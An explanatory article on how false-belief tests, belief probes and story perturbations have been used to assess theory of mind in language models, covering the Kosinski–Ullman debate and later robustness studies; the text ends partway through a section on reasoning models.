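# Probed belief representations and perturbation failures in language models' theory-of-mind tests

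## False-belief tests and the two kinds of evidence about language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to others and to predict behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 (Leslie, 1994), and for most of its history researchers have studied the ability in children and apes. In the past few years they have asked whether it also exists in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Michal Kosinski reported that these models pass tests written for children, and Tomer Ullman replied that they fail when the stories are changed slightly. Other researchers have examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

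### Two stories about a mistake

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue, followed by a question about that belief or the action it leads to. The belief has to be false because a true one tests very little. If Sally knows where her marble is, anyone else who knows this can say where she will look without considering her beliefs.

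Sally comes from the best-known version of the false-belief test. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Children must say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The correct answer, the basket, was given by 23 of the 27 children with neither autism nor Down's syndrome, 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome, and 4 of the 20 autistic children. Children generally pass by the age of about four. Psychologists call this form of the task unexpected transfer, because something changes while the character is away and her belief becomes outdated.

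In the other classic form, unexpected contents, nothing moves. A can in the fridge of a holiday flat is labelled "tuna" but contains sardines. Jill, a guest who has just arrived, reads the label and cannot see into the can, so she thinks it contains tuna. Her false belief comes from the misleading label rather than from missing an event.

Baron-Cohen's children watched dolls, whereas a language model gets a written story. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. A child watching the play has to notice for herself that Sally is out of the room, but a written version has to mention it, which hints that her absence matters.

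### Why each false-belief story needs a true-belief twin

One right answer about Sally proves little, because a child who missed Anne's move and thinks the marble never left the basket will also answer "the basket." Researchers therefore add a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character learns of the change. In this version, Sally watches through the door as Anne moves the marble to the box, so the right answer is "the box," and the child who missed the move gets it wrong.

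Controls also help detect other shortcuts. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, a study that included brain-damaged patients, includes a task in which a woman in a video points to a box and the participant has to show where a green object is. She is mistaken on the false-belief trials, so a participant could learn to always pick the opposite box, but doing so gives the wrong answer on the true-belief trials.

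A participant who passes both versions may still not be attributing beliefs. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a simpler rule that might be enough, perceptual access reasoning, which assumes that people who saw what happened get things right and people who didn't see it get them wrong. In a story with two locations, getting it wrong can only mean going to the old one, so the rule gives the correct answer whether or not Sally saw the move. The rule fails when Sally leaves the room and nobody touches the marble. Her belief is still true, but because her view was interrupted, the rule predicts that she will look in the wrong place.

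Researchers still disagree about this in children. Once children start to pass false-belief tasks, at around four, they begin to fail true-belief controls. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) compare two explanations. The children may be using the access rule without yet understanding belief, or they may understand belief but be confused by a question with such an obvious answer. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to William Fabricius, who favours the first explanation, defends the second. So a failed control does not settle whether even a four-year-old understands belief, and there is no reason to expect it to be more decisive for a language model.

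### Noor and the milk pitcher

Much of the research on language models uses one collection of stories, BigToM. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built it for *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) because they found that earlier tests were too few, had too few controls, or were too similar to stories that might have been in the models' training data. They began with a causal template in which a character's perception leads to a belief, and the belief and a desire together lead to an action. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, filled each slot in the template with one sentence. The researchers combined the sentences in 25 ways, so 200 filled templates gave 5,000 test items.

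The recurring example in this literature is a barista named Noor. A customer asks for oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the request swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The next sentence depends on the condition. In the true-belief condition it is "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk," while in the false-belief condition she does not see the swap. The rest of the story stays the same, so any change in a model's answer to the same question is due to that sentence.

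Gandhi and colleagues ask three kinds of question about her. The answer options below follow their poster on the work.

| Question | What the story reveals | True-belief answer | False-belief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief: what does Noor believe? | Whether she saw the swap | The pitcher holds almond milk | The pitcher holds oat milk |
| Forward action: what will Noor do? | Whether she saw the swap | Go back to the fridge for oat milk | Make the latte with the milk in the pitcher |
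| Backward belief: what does Noor believe? | What she did next | The pitcher holds almond milk | The pitcher holds oat milk |

The forward-action question adds a step, since a model has to infer what Noor believes from what she saw, and then what she will do. The backward-belief question is the hardest, because the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap and the model has to infer her belief from her behaviour. If she goes back to the fridge, she presumably knows about the almond milk. Human participants also found this question hard, scoring 82% on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one.

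Gandhi and colleagues credit a model with a false-belief success only if it also passes the true-belief version of the same story. The share of stories on which a model gets both versions right, called joint accuracy, is a much harsher measure than an average. A model that ignores the coworker answers "oat milk" every time, so it scores 100% on the false-belief stories, 0% on the true-belief ones, and 0% jointly. A model that always reports what is really in the pitcher also scores 0% jointly. Random guessing gives 50% on each version and about 25% jointly.

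The March 2023 version of GPT-4, given no worked examples, reached a joint accuracy of 97% on forward belief, 79% on forward action and 40% on backward belief. On backward belief, it scored 86% for true beliefs and 53% for false ones. Most of the other models that Gandhi and colleagues tested struggled with false beliefs even on the forward-action question. These are old systems, and current ones routinely pass the classic tasks.

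Two further variations recur in later work. One states Noor's initial belief outright ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk"). Many models then stuck to the stated belief even after Noor had watched the swap, although stating it should make the task easier. The other variation replaces the swap with something irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play. This control would expose a model that had merely learned to pick the changed state whenever the character sees something happen. The access rule is harder to rule out, because it gives the right answer to both of Noor's forward-belief questions.

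### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then processes these vectors in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each word position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Some of that output comes from attention heads, components that copy information from earlier word positions to later ones. The rest comes from components that work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next word.

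An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and word position, whether in the residual stream or in a single attention head. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text. When the model processes "The coworker swaps the milk", it has not yet read whether Noor notices, and it cannot later revise what it computed there. Any representation of her mistaken belief must therefore appear at the sentence about what she saw, or later. This is why the position of a finding in the text matters so much in the internal studies.

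The simplest tool for examining activations is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. The experimenter gives the model many stories, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and records the activations at the end. She then fits the weights so that the sum separates true statements from false ones, and tests the probe on held-out stories.

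Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes of this kind on BigToM, giving each statement two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to the character, and the oracle label records whether it is true according to someone who knows everything in the story.

| Story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
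| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The two labels differ only in the false-belief story, so with true-belief stories alone, nobody could tell whether a probe had picked up Noor's belief or the facts. The oracle label also requires less information, since it depends only on the statement and the final state of the pitcher. To get the protagonist label, the model must also take into account what Noor saw.

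Unlike probing, steering changes the model's activations. The experimenter adds a chosen vector to them while the model runs and checks whether its answers change. The vector can come from a trained probe, as in Zhu and colleagues' work. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the difference in activations between positive and negative examples of the behaviour they wanted. If the model's answer changes from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the added vector has affected it. But a vector that pushes the model towards the outdated answer in every story would also raise its false-belief score, so steering experiments need the true-belief control as much as behavioural experiments do. They also need a comparison with random vectors, in case any disturbance would have the same effect.

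An interchange intervention is more exact. The experimenter runs the model on the story in which Noor sees the swap and saves the activations at one layer and word position. She then runs it on the story in which Noor does not see the swap and replaces the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones. If these activations carry the information about what Noor saw, the model's answer should change from oat milk to almond milk, even though Noor still misses the swap in the text the model is given. Unlike a steering vector, the inserted activations are ones the model produced for a real story.

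### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Behavioural tests show what a model answers, while internal studies show what information it carries and, in the better studies, what information it uses. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about machine theory of mind to a similar split. Some researchers ask whether a model's answers match people's, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that returns the right product for every pair of numbers in a test. Whether it "can multiply" depends on whether one means giving the right answers or computing them as people do.

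Such shortcuts are easy to miss. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens, without using any information about Anne's beliefs.

Wrong answers can also mislead. A model may fail a test because the story is long, has many characters, or requires some physical knowledge, even if the model can track beliefs well. Bortoletto and colleagues also report that probing can sometimes recover the correct belief from a model whose answer is wrong. A purely behavioural test would score such a model as having failed to track the belief.

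A successful belief probe is not enough to show that the model knew the answer and did not give it, because activations carry a lot of information that plays no part in a given answer. A probe for Noor's occupation would very probably succeed too, but nobody would infer that the model uses her job to work out what she thinks is in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues' own probes left it unclear whether the model's reasoning drew on the information the probes had found.

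When a probe finds Noor's belief in a model that has given the wrong answer about it, there are at least two explanations. The model may have computed the belief, then lost it or overridden it with the facts before answering. Or the probe may have found a pattern that the model never uses. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by intervening at a particular point between the story and the answer, provided they have said beforehand what the intervention should change. Adding more test stories or making the probe more accurate will not distinguish them.

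## The success of GPT-3.5 and the story changes that reversed it

Much of the argument about theory of mind in language models goes back to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave false-belief stories to nine language models released between 2018 and 2022. GPT-3.5, the newest, solved 37 of the 40 tasks, which he considered comparable to the performance of nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then changed a few details in two of the stories, and GPT-3.5 got nearly all of the altered versions wrong.

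### Sam's popcorn and John's cat

The classic stories might have been in GPT-3.5's training data, so research assistants who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 20 new unexpected-contents stories and 20 new unexpected-transfer ones. In one unexpected-contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label, but she has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it.

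Kosinski did not ask the model questions. He gave it the story followed by the start of a sentence, and recorded how probable the model made each word that could come next. He reset the model after every completion, so it could not build on its earlier answers. Three sentences followed Sam's story:

- Sam opens the bag and "can clearly see that it is full of". GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%.
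- "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" 99%.
- "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". It gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%.

He added the third sentence because the word "believes" might suggest that the belief is false, since writers seldom mention correct beliefs.

In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and then John comes home. In GPT-3.5's responses, the cat jumps out of the box (100%), but John thinks it is in the basket (98%) and will look for it there (98%).

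Kosinski also checked for simple shortcuts. He shuffled the words of both stories 10,000 times, and GPT-3.5 produced the right pattern of three answers for only 3% of the shuffled bag stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories. Guessing would give 12.5%, so word counts alone did not explain the success. He then fed the model each story one sentence at a time. The probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn" were both about 50% after the story had mentioned the label and Sam's unfamiliarity with the bag. The probability of "chocolate" rose to about 80% when the story added that she could not see inside, and fell to almost zero when she opened the bag. In a longer version of the cat story, Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John will look in the basket dropped to 10% at that point, so GPT-3.5 was not just naming the container that John had used.

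To solve a task, a model had to complete all three sentences correctly for the original story and for a reversed one, in which, for example, a bag of chocolate has a "popcorn" label. GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the 20 contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%, which Kosinski compared with seven-year-olds, and the original version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30%. The smaller models solved almost none. Since nobody had set out to build theory of mind into these systems, he suggested that it had emerged as a by-product of learning language. The alternative was that GPT-3.5 had found some unknown pattern in language that solves the tasks without theory of mind. In that case, he argued, psychologists would have to ask whether children use the pattern too. (Ullman rejects this dilemma, partly because people can judge a mind by more than its answers.)

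The scored tasks had no true-belief control. The reversed stories do not substitute for one, because a model that always completes the belief sentences with the word on the label gets both the original and the reversed version right.

### Eight changes to two stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each and gave the variations to GPT-3.5 with the same set-up. The table sorts them by the inference they require. "First sentence" means the one about what Sam believes or John thinks, and "second sentence" means the one about what Sam loves eating or where John will look. In variation 2D, both sentences are about Mark.

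| Inference needed | Change | Sensible answer | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (1A) | The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate 95% | Popcorn 58% |
| Perception (2A) | A glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and box | Box | Chest 94% | Chest 90% |
| Perception (2B) | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | Basket 97% | Basket 74% |
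| Literacy (1B) | Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate 98% | Chocolate 78% |
| Testimony (1C) | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate 97% | Chocolate 81% |
| Testimony (2C) | Mark phones John about moving the cat | Box | Basket 97% | Basket 94% |
| Authorship (1D) | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | Chocolate 87% | Chocolate 63% |
| Another character's view (2D) | The sentences are about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket 99% | Basket 54% |

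Fifteen of the sixteen completions are wrong. The exception is in the transparent-bag story, which is worth going through in full.

Ullman changes the story to say that the bag is clear plastic and its contents are visible, and removes the sentence saying that Sam cannot see inside. Sam still reads the label. A person would infer that she sees the popcorn and that the label is a mistake or a joke. On the first sentence, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%. On the second, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

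An earlier version of the paper reported that both sentences had gone wrong. Ullman later corrected this, and as far as he could tell the cause was a stray double space just before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space in the prompt, "chocolate" came out ahead on the second sentence, by 53% to 39%. (The paper prints "chocolate" next to both figures, but the 39% is presumably for "popcorn".)

So a barely noticeable space was enough to change the model's preferred answer. This behaviour is brittle, but not specifically about minds, since a space carries no information about what Sam can see. It is also a reason not to read much into any single completion near 50%. A comparison with the original opaque bag is more useful. Making the bag transparent cut the probability of "chocolate" in the second sentence from 82% to 36%, so the transparency did affect the model's answer. In the first sentence,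 the probability fell only from 99% to 95%, which is roughly what one would expect if the word "believes" does hint at a mistake, as Kosinski had feared. The wording of the second sentence also differs slightly between the two papers ("delighted to have found" in Ullman's), and this may have affected the result too, given that a space could.

The other two perception variations involve John's cat. In 2A the containers are transparent, so John could see the cat as soon as he came in. GPT-3.5 still predicted that he would look in the chest, even when Ullman wrote that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box. In 2B the cat sits on top of the basket and later on top of the box, in plain view.

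Variation 1B differs from the others because the story offers no good way to complete the prompt. Sam cannot read, so the label gives her no reason to think that the bag contains chocolate, and she has no reason to think it contains popcorn either. Ullman asks only that the model not answer "chocolate", which is fair, but the model still has to give some answer.

In the testimony variations, somebody tells the character the truth. Sam's friend has told her that the bag contains popcorn and to ignore the label, and the story says that Sam believes her friend. Ullman admits that one could invent excuses for the model, such as Sam changing her mind after reading the label. In variation 2C, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. The model made similar mistakes when John himself asked Mark to move it.

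Variation 1D goes further by having Sam fill the bag with popcorn and write the "chocolate" label herself, so the label should not fool her. Ullman noticed across several attempts that GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards the label when Sam read it at the end of the story, and he uses this variation to illustrate the pattern.

For 2D, Ullman barely changed the events but asked about Mark. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should look for it there. A model that had learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look where the object isn't might give the same answer for both men. GPT-3.5 did, although on the second sentence it gave the basket a probability of only 54%, against 43% for the box.

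Some of the wording favours the wrong answer. All four cat variations keep the closing remark that John does not know what happened in the room while he was away (in 2D, that neither man knows). This is harmless in the original story, but after Mark's phone call it nearly contradicts the story, and a reader could take it as a hint that John is still mistaken. Most people would probably answer "the box" anyway, but Ullman reports no human participants, so the "sensible answer" in each row is a judgement rather than a measurement.

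### A familiar answer that is now wrong

Ullman concludes from the testimony story that the model's reasoning is sensitive to "small irrelevant perturbations". The double space fits that description, but his eight variations are relevant changes. In seven of them the correct answer flips, and in 1B the story no longer supports the original answer. GPT-3.5 failed by mostly keeping its original answer.

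A single habit would produce all eight failures, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. A model that always names the label on the bag and the place where the cat was when John left would fail every variation. A model that always names what is really in the bag and where the cat really is would pass all eight by Ullman's standard, without considering anyone's beliefs. The variations are informative because the same model had passed the original stories. Scored in pairs, as joint accuracy requires, GPT-3.5's completions of the first sentence get zero.

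Kosinski had written that he could see no pattern that would solve his tasks without theory of mind. "Repeat the label" is such a pattern, but it is too simple to explain everything GPT-3.5 did, since the model changed its answer when Sam opened the bag and when Mark moved the cat in front of John. A better guess is that the model accounted for what a character saw when the story described the character seeing it, but not when this had to be inferred from clear plastic or a protruding tail. That still wouldn't explain the testimony stories, which state outright that the character believes what she or he has heard.

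### Whether one failure can outweigh many successes

Ullman thinks it is a mistake to average the eight failures on two stories with the 37 solved tasks. Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply. It answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its success rate is above 99%, but it would be odd to say that the machine has 99% learned to multiply. A general procedure would also work on larger numbers, so the failure suggests that the machine had memorised its answers.

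He also thinks researchers should begin with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, rather than treat having it and lacking it as equally likely, because people readily see minds where there are none, as they see faces in clouds.

The multiplication argument works well for multiplication, partly because 213 × 261 requires no other skill that could explain a wrong answer. Even so, the kind of error matters more than the fact that there was one. A schoolchild who knows the procedure but forgets to carry a digit might write 55,493 instead of 55,593, which is a slip in a real calculation. A machine that answers 21 has probably looked up something it had stored. GPT-3.5 does badly by this standard. It completed the first sentence with the old story's answer every time, with a probability of 97% or higher in five of the eight variations, which is much more like answering 21. Some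 of its completions of the second sentence, such as the near-tie about where Mark will look, are more like a slip.

The argument that one kind of failure cancels any number of successes is too strong. If it were right, psychologists would have no reason to disagree about four-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks but fail the true-belief controls. The failures Ullman found therefore count heavily against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability like that of a nine-year-old, but less against the weaker claim that it sometimes used information about what a character had seen.

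Kosinski replied to Ullman in the revised version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kosinski points out that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight stories that the model failed. A few failures, he argues, do not show that the model fails every task, or what share of tasks it fails. He adds that no experiment can prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

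The complaint about numbers is fair. Ullman had one handmade story for most types of change and says he tried more cases than he described, so nobody can estimate a failure rate from them. But the swan analogy doesn't address his main point. He denied that GPT-3.5 solved the tasks by reasoning about beliefs, not that it could solve some of them, and for that question it matters which tasks it fails and how. If no experiment can prove the absence of theory of mind, then the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that it is present, as Ullman wanted.

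Kosinski's other objection is stronger. GPT-3.5 may have failed the transparent-container stories because it did not understand transparency, just as some poor children once failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was. Ullman had already made a similar concession about the change from "in" to "on", saying that the failure may be one of theory of mind, scene understanding or reasoning about spatial relations. In a 2025 review, Hu, Ullman and a third author went further, warning that adversarial test items can shift what is being tested from theory of mind to more general reasoning.

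Later experiments partly support this objection. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models do significantly better when the story spells out inferences that people make without noticing, for example that someone looking at a transparent bag sees what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this to mean that many of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, since a system that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

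That explains 1A and 2A well, and perhaps 2B, but it doesn't help much with the others. The reader doesn't need to know anything about plastic to answer correctly when Sam's friend has told her what is in the bag, or when the question is where Mark will look for a cat he moved himself. Those stories are better evidence for Ullman's conclusion, although the transparent bag is better known.

### Kosinski's stricter test

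Kosinski himself made the most thorough check of Ullman's claim about GPT-3.5. In 2023 he revised the 40 tasks at reviewers' request and gave each false-belief story three true-belief controls. He acknowledged that critics such as Ullman had helped him improve the method.

In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin calls to say the bag contains popcorn and Sam believes the cousin. In the controls for the cat story, John is present when Mark moves the cat, Mark phones to say he has moved it, or Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back. The last control is clever because a model that relies on the access rule will predict that John will look for the cat in the box.

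Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, and every story is followed by two sentences for the model to complete, one about reality and one about the character's belief. The new belief sentence for the bag story avoids the word "believes". Sam phones a friend about her find, and the model fills in what she says is in the bag. A model solves a task only if it completes all 16 sentences correctly. Guessing between two words each time would succeed about once in 65,000 tries, compared with once in 64 for the preprint's six sentences.

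The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks). When Sam's cousin had told her about the popcorn, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 had answered "chocolate" 97% of the time in a very similar story. When Sam had looked inside the bag, GPT-4 still answered "chocolate" in 11.5% of completions.

GPT-3.5, which the revised paper calls GPT-3-davinci-003, did far worse than GPT-4. By that paper's count, it solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after the stories were revised, and 20% when it also had to pass the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% with the same changes. Kosinski had objected that Ullman's examples gave no failure rate, but these results provide one, from 40 tasks that Ullman had not chosen. They support Ullman's view of GPT-3.5, at least to the extent that most of the model's apparent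 success disappeared when matched controls were included.

All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the fall. If errors were random, a model that got 90% of individual sentences right would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 97% right would solve about 61%. The errors were probably not random, but the task scores alone can't show whether GPT-3.5 failed most of the controls in each task or just one or two.

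The comparison with children is also loose. Kosinski says GPT-4's score of 75% matches that of six-year-olds, based on averages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies of false-belief tasks. The children in those studies did not have to get 16 answers right to earn one point, and some six-year-olds might well have failed the true-belief controls.

The new controls also don't cover everything that Ullman tried. None of them has a character who cannot read or who wrote the label, none includes a question about Mark, and they use an opened bag instead of a transparent one. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the newer models did so much better because their makers had trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. They argue that a model trained in this way would infer false beliefs too often, and they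 propose a transparent container as the test. Ullman had run that test on GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and the result was ambiguous for the reason Kosinski gave. A model that doesn't understand transparency fails in the same way as one trained on too many false-belief stories. Pang and colleagues' other proposal, to use stories with a radically different pattern from the published ones, would be more informative.

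Kosinski partly answers the worry about training. An assistant wrote his false-belief scenarios in August 2021, and the training data of the models he tested ended before September of that year. But a company can keep updating a model that people can use only through its servers, and Hu and colleagues warn that new test items then get "trained away", meaning the model answers them correctly but still computes its answers the same way.

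Ullman had declined to publish a program for generating variations for much the same reason. Given a large enough set of examples, a model could learn to pass that set, and researchers would still not know what it had learned. Other researchers have since built larger sets of altered stories. Ullman apologised to them in a footnote for probably having spoiled his own eight as tests.

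## Which changes to the stories break later models

Ullman's eight stories were too few to show which kinds of change cause failures, so other researchers built larger tests. The best-known early one is *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, which first appeared in May 2023. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioner. Later papers usually cite it alongside Ullman's as evidence that models do worse when stories change slightly and may rely on shortcuts learned from their training data, though the models of that time are now obsolete.

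### Ten kinds of change

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested each kind of change separately in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven false-belief scenarios by hand and up to ten altered versions of each. Five of the ten changes come from Ullman and five are new. They left out Ullman's trusted phone call, and the closest replacement is a sister who usually lies.

As in Kosinski's revised test, a template turned every story into 16 questions. Some are about what is really in the container, or what a character who knows the truth believes. The whole set has 1,088 questions, but judging by the percentages, each kind of change has at most 14 false-belief questions, and one has only eight.

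Nickel and colleagues gave the questions to six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote intermediate steps. Meta's Llama 3 70B was the best of the six.

| Change | Example | Six models, direct | Six models, with steps | Llama 3, direct | Llama 3, with steps |
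|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Esther reads "vegetables" on a bag of sweets | 67 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about someone else | Where does Carl think the ice cream is? | 72 | 77 | 93 | 93 |
| Unrelated details | Aya's bottle stands near some museum pieces | 67 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Automatic change | Charlie's green mangos ripen without his knowledge | 56 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| Past pattern | Esther's bag has always held sweets | 51 | 52 | 67 | 92 |
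| Late label | Charlie filled the box himself | 46 | 50 | 43 | 43 |
| Transparent container | Esther can see the sweets | 39 | 44 | 43 | 57 |
| Sentiment | Esther guesses from a gift card what her parents bought | 38 | 26 | 50 | 57 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36 | 61 | 67 | 75 |
| Uninformative label | Charlie cannot read | 35 | 27 | 25 | 38 |
| Changed preposition | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 33 | 24 | 20 | 40 |

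When the models answered directly, adding unrelated details, the only plainly irrelevant change, made no difference on average. Asking about another character didn't lower their scores either, although GPT-3.5 had failed Ullman's version of that question. When the models wrote out their reasoning steps, they scored 11 to 13 points lower on these two kinds of story than on the originals, but still much higher than on the other altered stories. They did badly when the change called for a new inference, especially about what a character could see or read. "Brittle" is therefore a slightly misleading word for these models, since they mostly coped with irrelevant details.

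Several scores are also well below the 50% that guessing would give. Mixtral answered 93% of the original questions correctly but only 7% of those about transparent containers, which is probably one out of 14. It most likely kept giving the answer that fits an opaque container, as GPT-3.5 had done.

Most of the individual figures are very uncertain because there are so few questions. Llama 3's 43% on transparent containers has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 67%, so the order of neighbouring rows in the table means little. Llama 3's overall fall of 38 percentage points is much better established, with an interval from 23 to 53 points.

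Nickel and colleagues report a steep drop for all six models, but this holds only when the models wrote down their steps. When the models answered directly, only Mixtral, Llama 3 and DBRX did clearly worse on the altered stories than on the originals. Vicuna and Yi did better on the altered stories, because they had already failed most of the originals.

Nickel and colleagues also define a "robust" theory of mind as scoring above 50% on all ten changes, and a "limited robust" one as scoring above 50% on at least five. No model meets the first standard, and they give the second label to Llama 3 and DBRX. But in their table, Llama 3 scores above 50% on only four changes when it answers directly, while the older Llama 2, which doesn't get the label, does so on five. Flipping a coin would get more than half of 14 questions right about 40% of the time, so these labels are best ignored.

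### Writing down the belief after every sentence

The "with steps" columns show results from chain-of-thought prompting, where a model is asked to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Here the prompt began with one worked example, and the model had to state what the protagonist believed after each sentence of the story.

This helped a great deal on the original stories and much less on the altered ones. Every model improved on the change involving the lying sister, but average accuracy fell on four others: the ripening mangos, the gift card, the character who cannot read and the changed preposition.

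Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail decides the answer in such stories, and that the model gives it less weight as more steps follow. If Charlie cannot read, for example, the model must still take that into account when a label appears several sentences later. This explanation is plausible, but Llama 3 did not lose accuracy on any of the ten changes when it wrote down its steps. Its accuracy rose by 25 points on the past-pattern stories, which also depend on an early detail. The harm may therefore be due more to the weakness of some models than to written reasoning itself.

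To check the steps, Nickel and colleagues annotated every sentence of every story with the beliefs that the protagonist could reasonably hold at that point. For Esther's bag of sweets, the correct sequence is "unknown" for the first four sentences and "vegetables" once she reads the label. A model that writes "sweets" after the sentence about the contents wrongly attributes the reader's knowledge to Esther, even if it ends up with "vegetables". A chain of steps counted as correct only if it matched an entire annotated sequence, apart from skipped repetitions.

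Correct reasoning chains tended to go with correct answers. The correlation ranged from 0.31 for Yi to 0.58 for Llama 3, and four of the six models passed 0.4, the threshold Nickel and colleagues had set for calling a model's reasoning faithful. The researchers conclude that the models mostly follow their written reasoning and fail because that reasoning is flawed.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They don't measure how often the chains were correct. A chain has to end with the right belief to count as correct, so a model that repeats its last written belief as its answer will produce a positive correlation however it arrived at that belief. Mixtral's answers improved with written steps even when the steps were wrong, which Nickel and colleagues call a placebo effect.

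### Models trained to reason

Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models, the type that now leads most benchmarks, because they could not control the format of their reasoning steps. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, rewarding chains of thought that end in the right answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four: GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off, so they tested it with and without reasoning.

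The standard tests were too easy to reveal much. All the models passed the ordinary Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini erred on the harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case his originals had been in the training data. In one, Jake finds a see-through box of children's toys labelled "nike shoes". Each story in the table has two questions, worth one point each. A model got half a point if its reasoning was close to correct or if it corrected itself when asked to explain.

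| Story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a wrong label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Friend reveals the contents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Flower moved from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
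| Flower moved from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's versions of the testimony and late-label stories with great confidence, while the reasoning models got nearly full marks on them. GPT-5 lost a whole point on the road sign story, but that question asks which way a driver who cannot read the sign will turn, and the answer isn't in the story.

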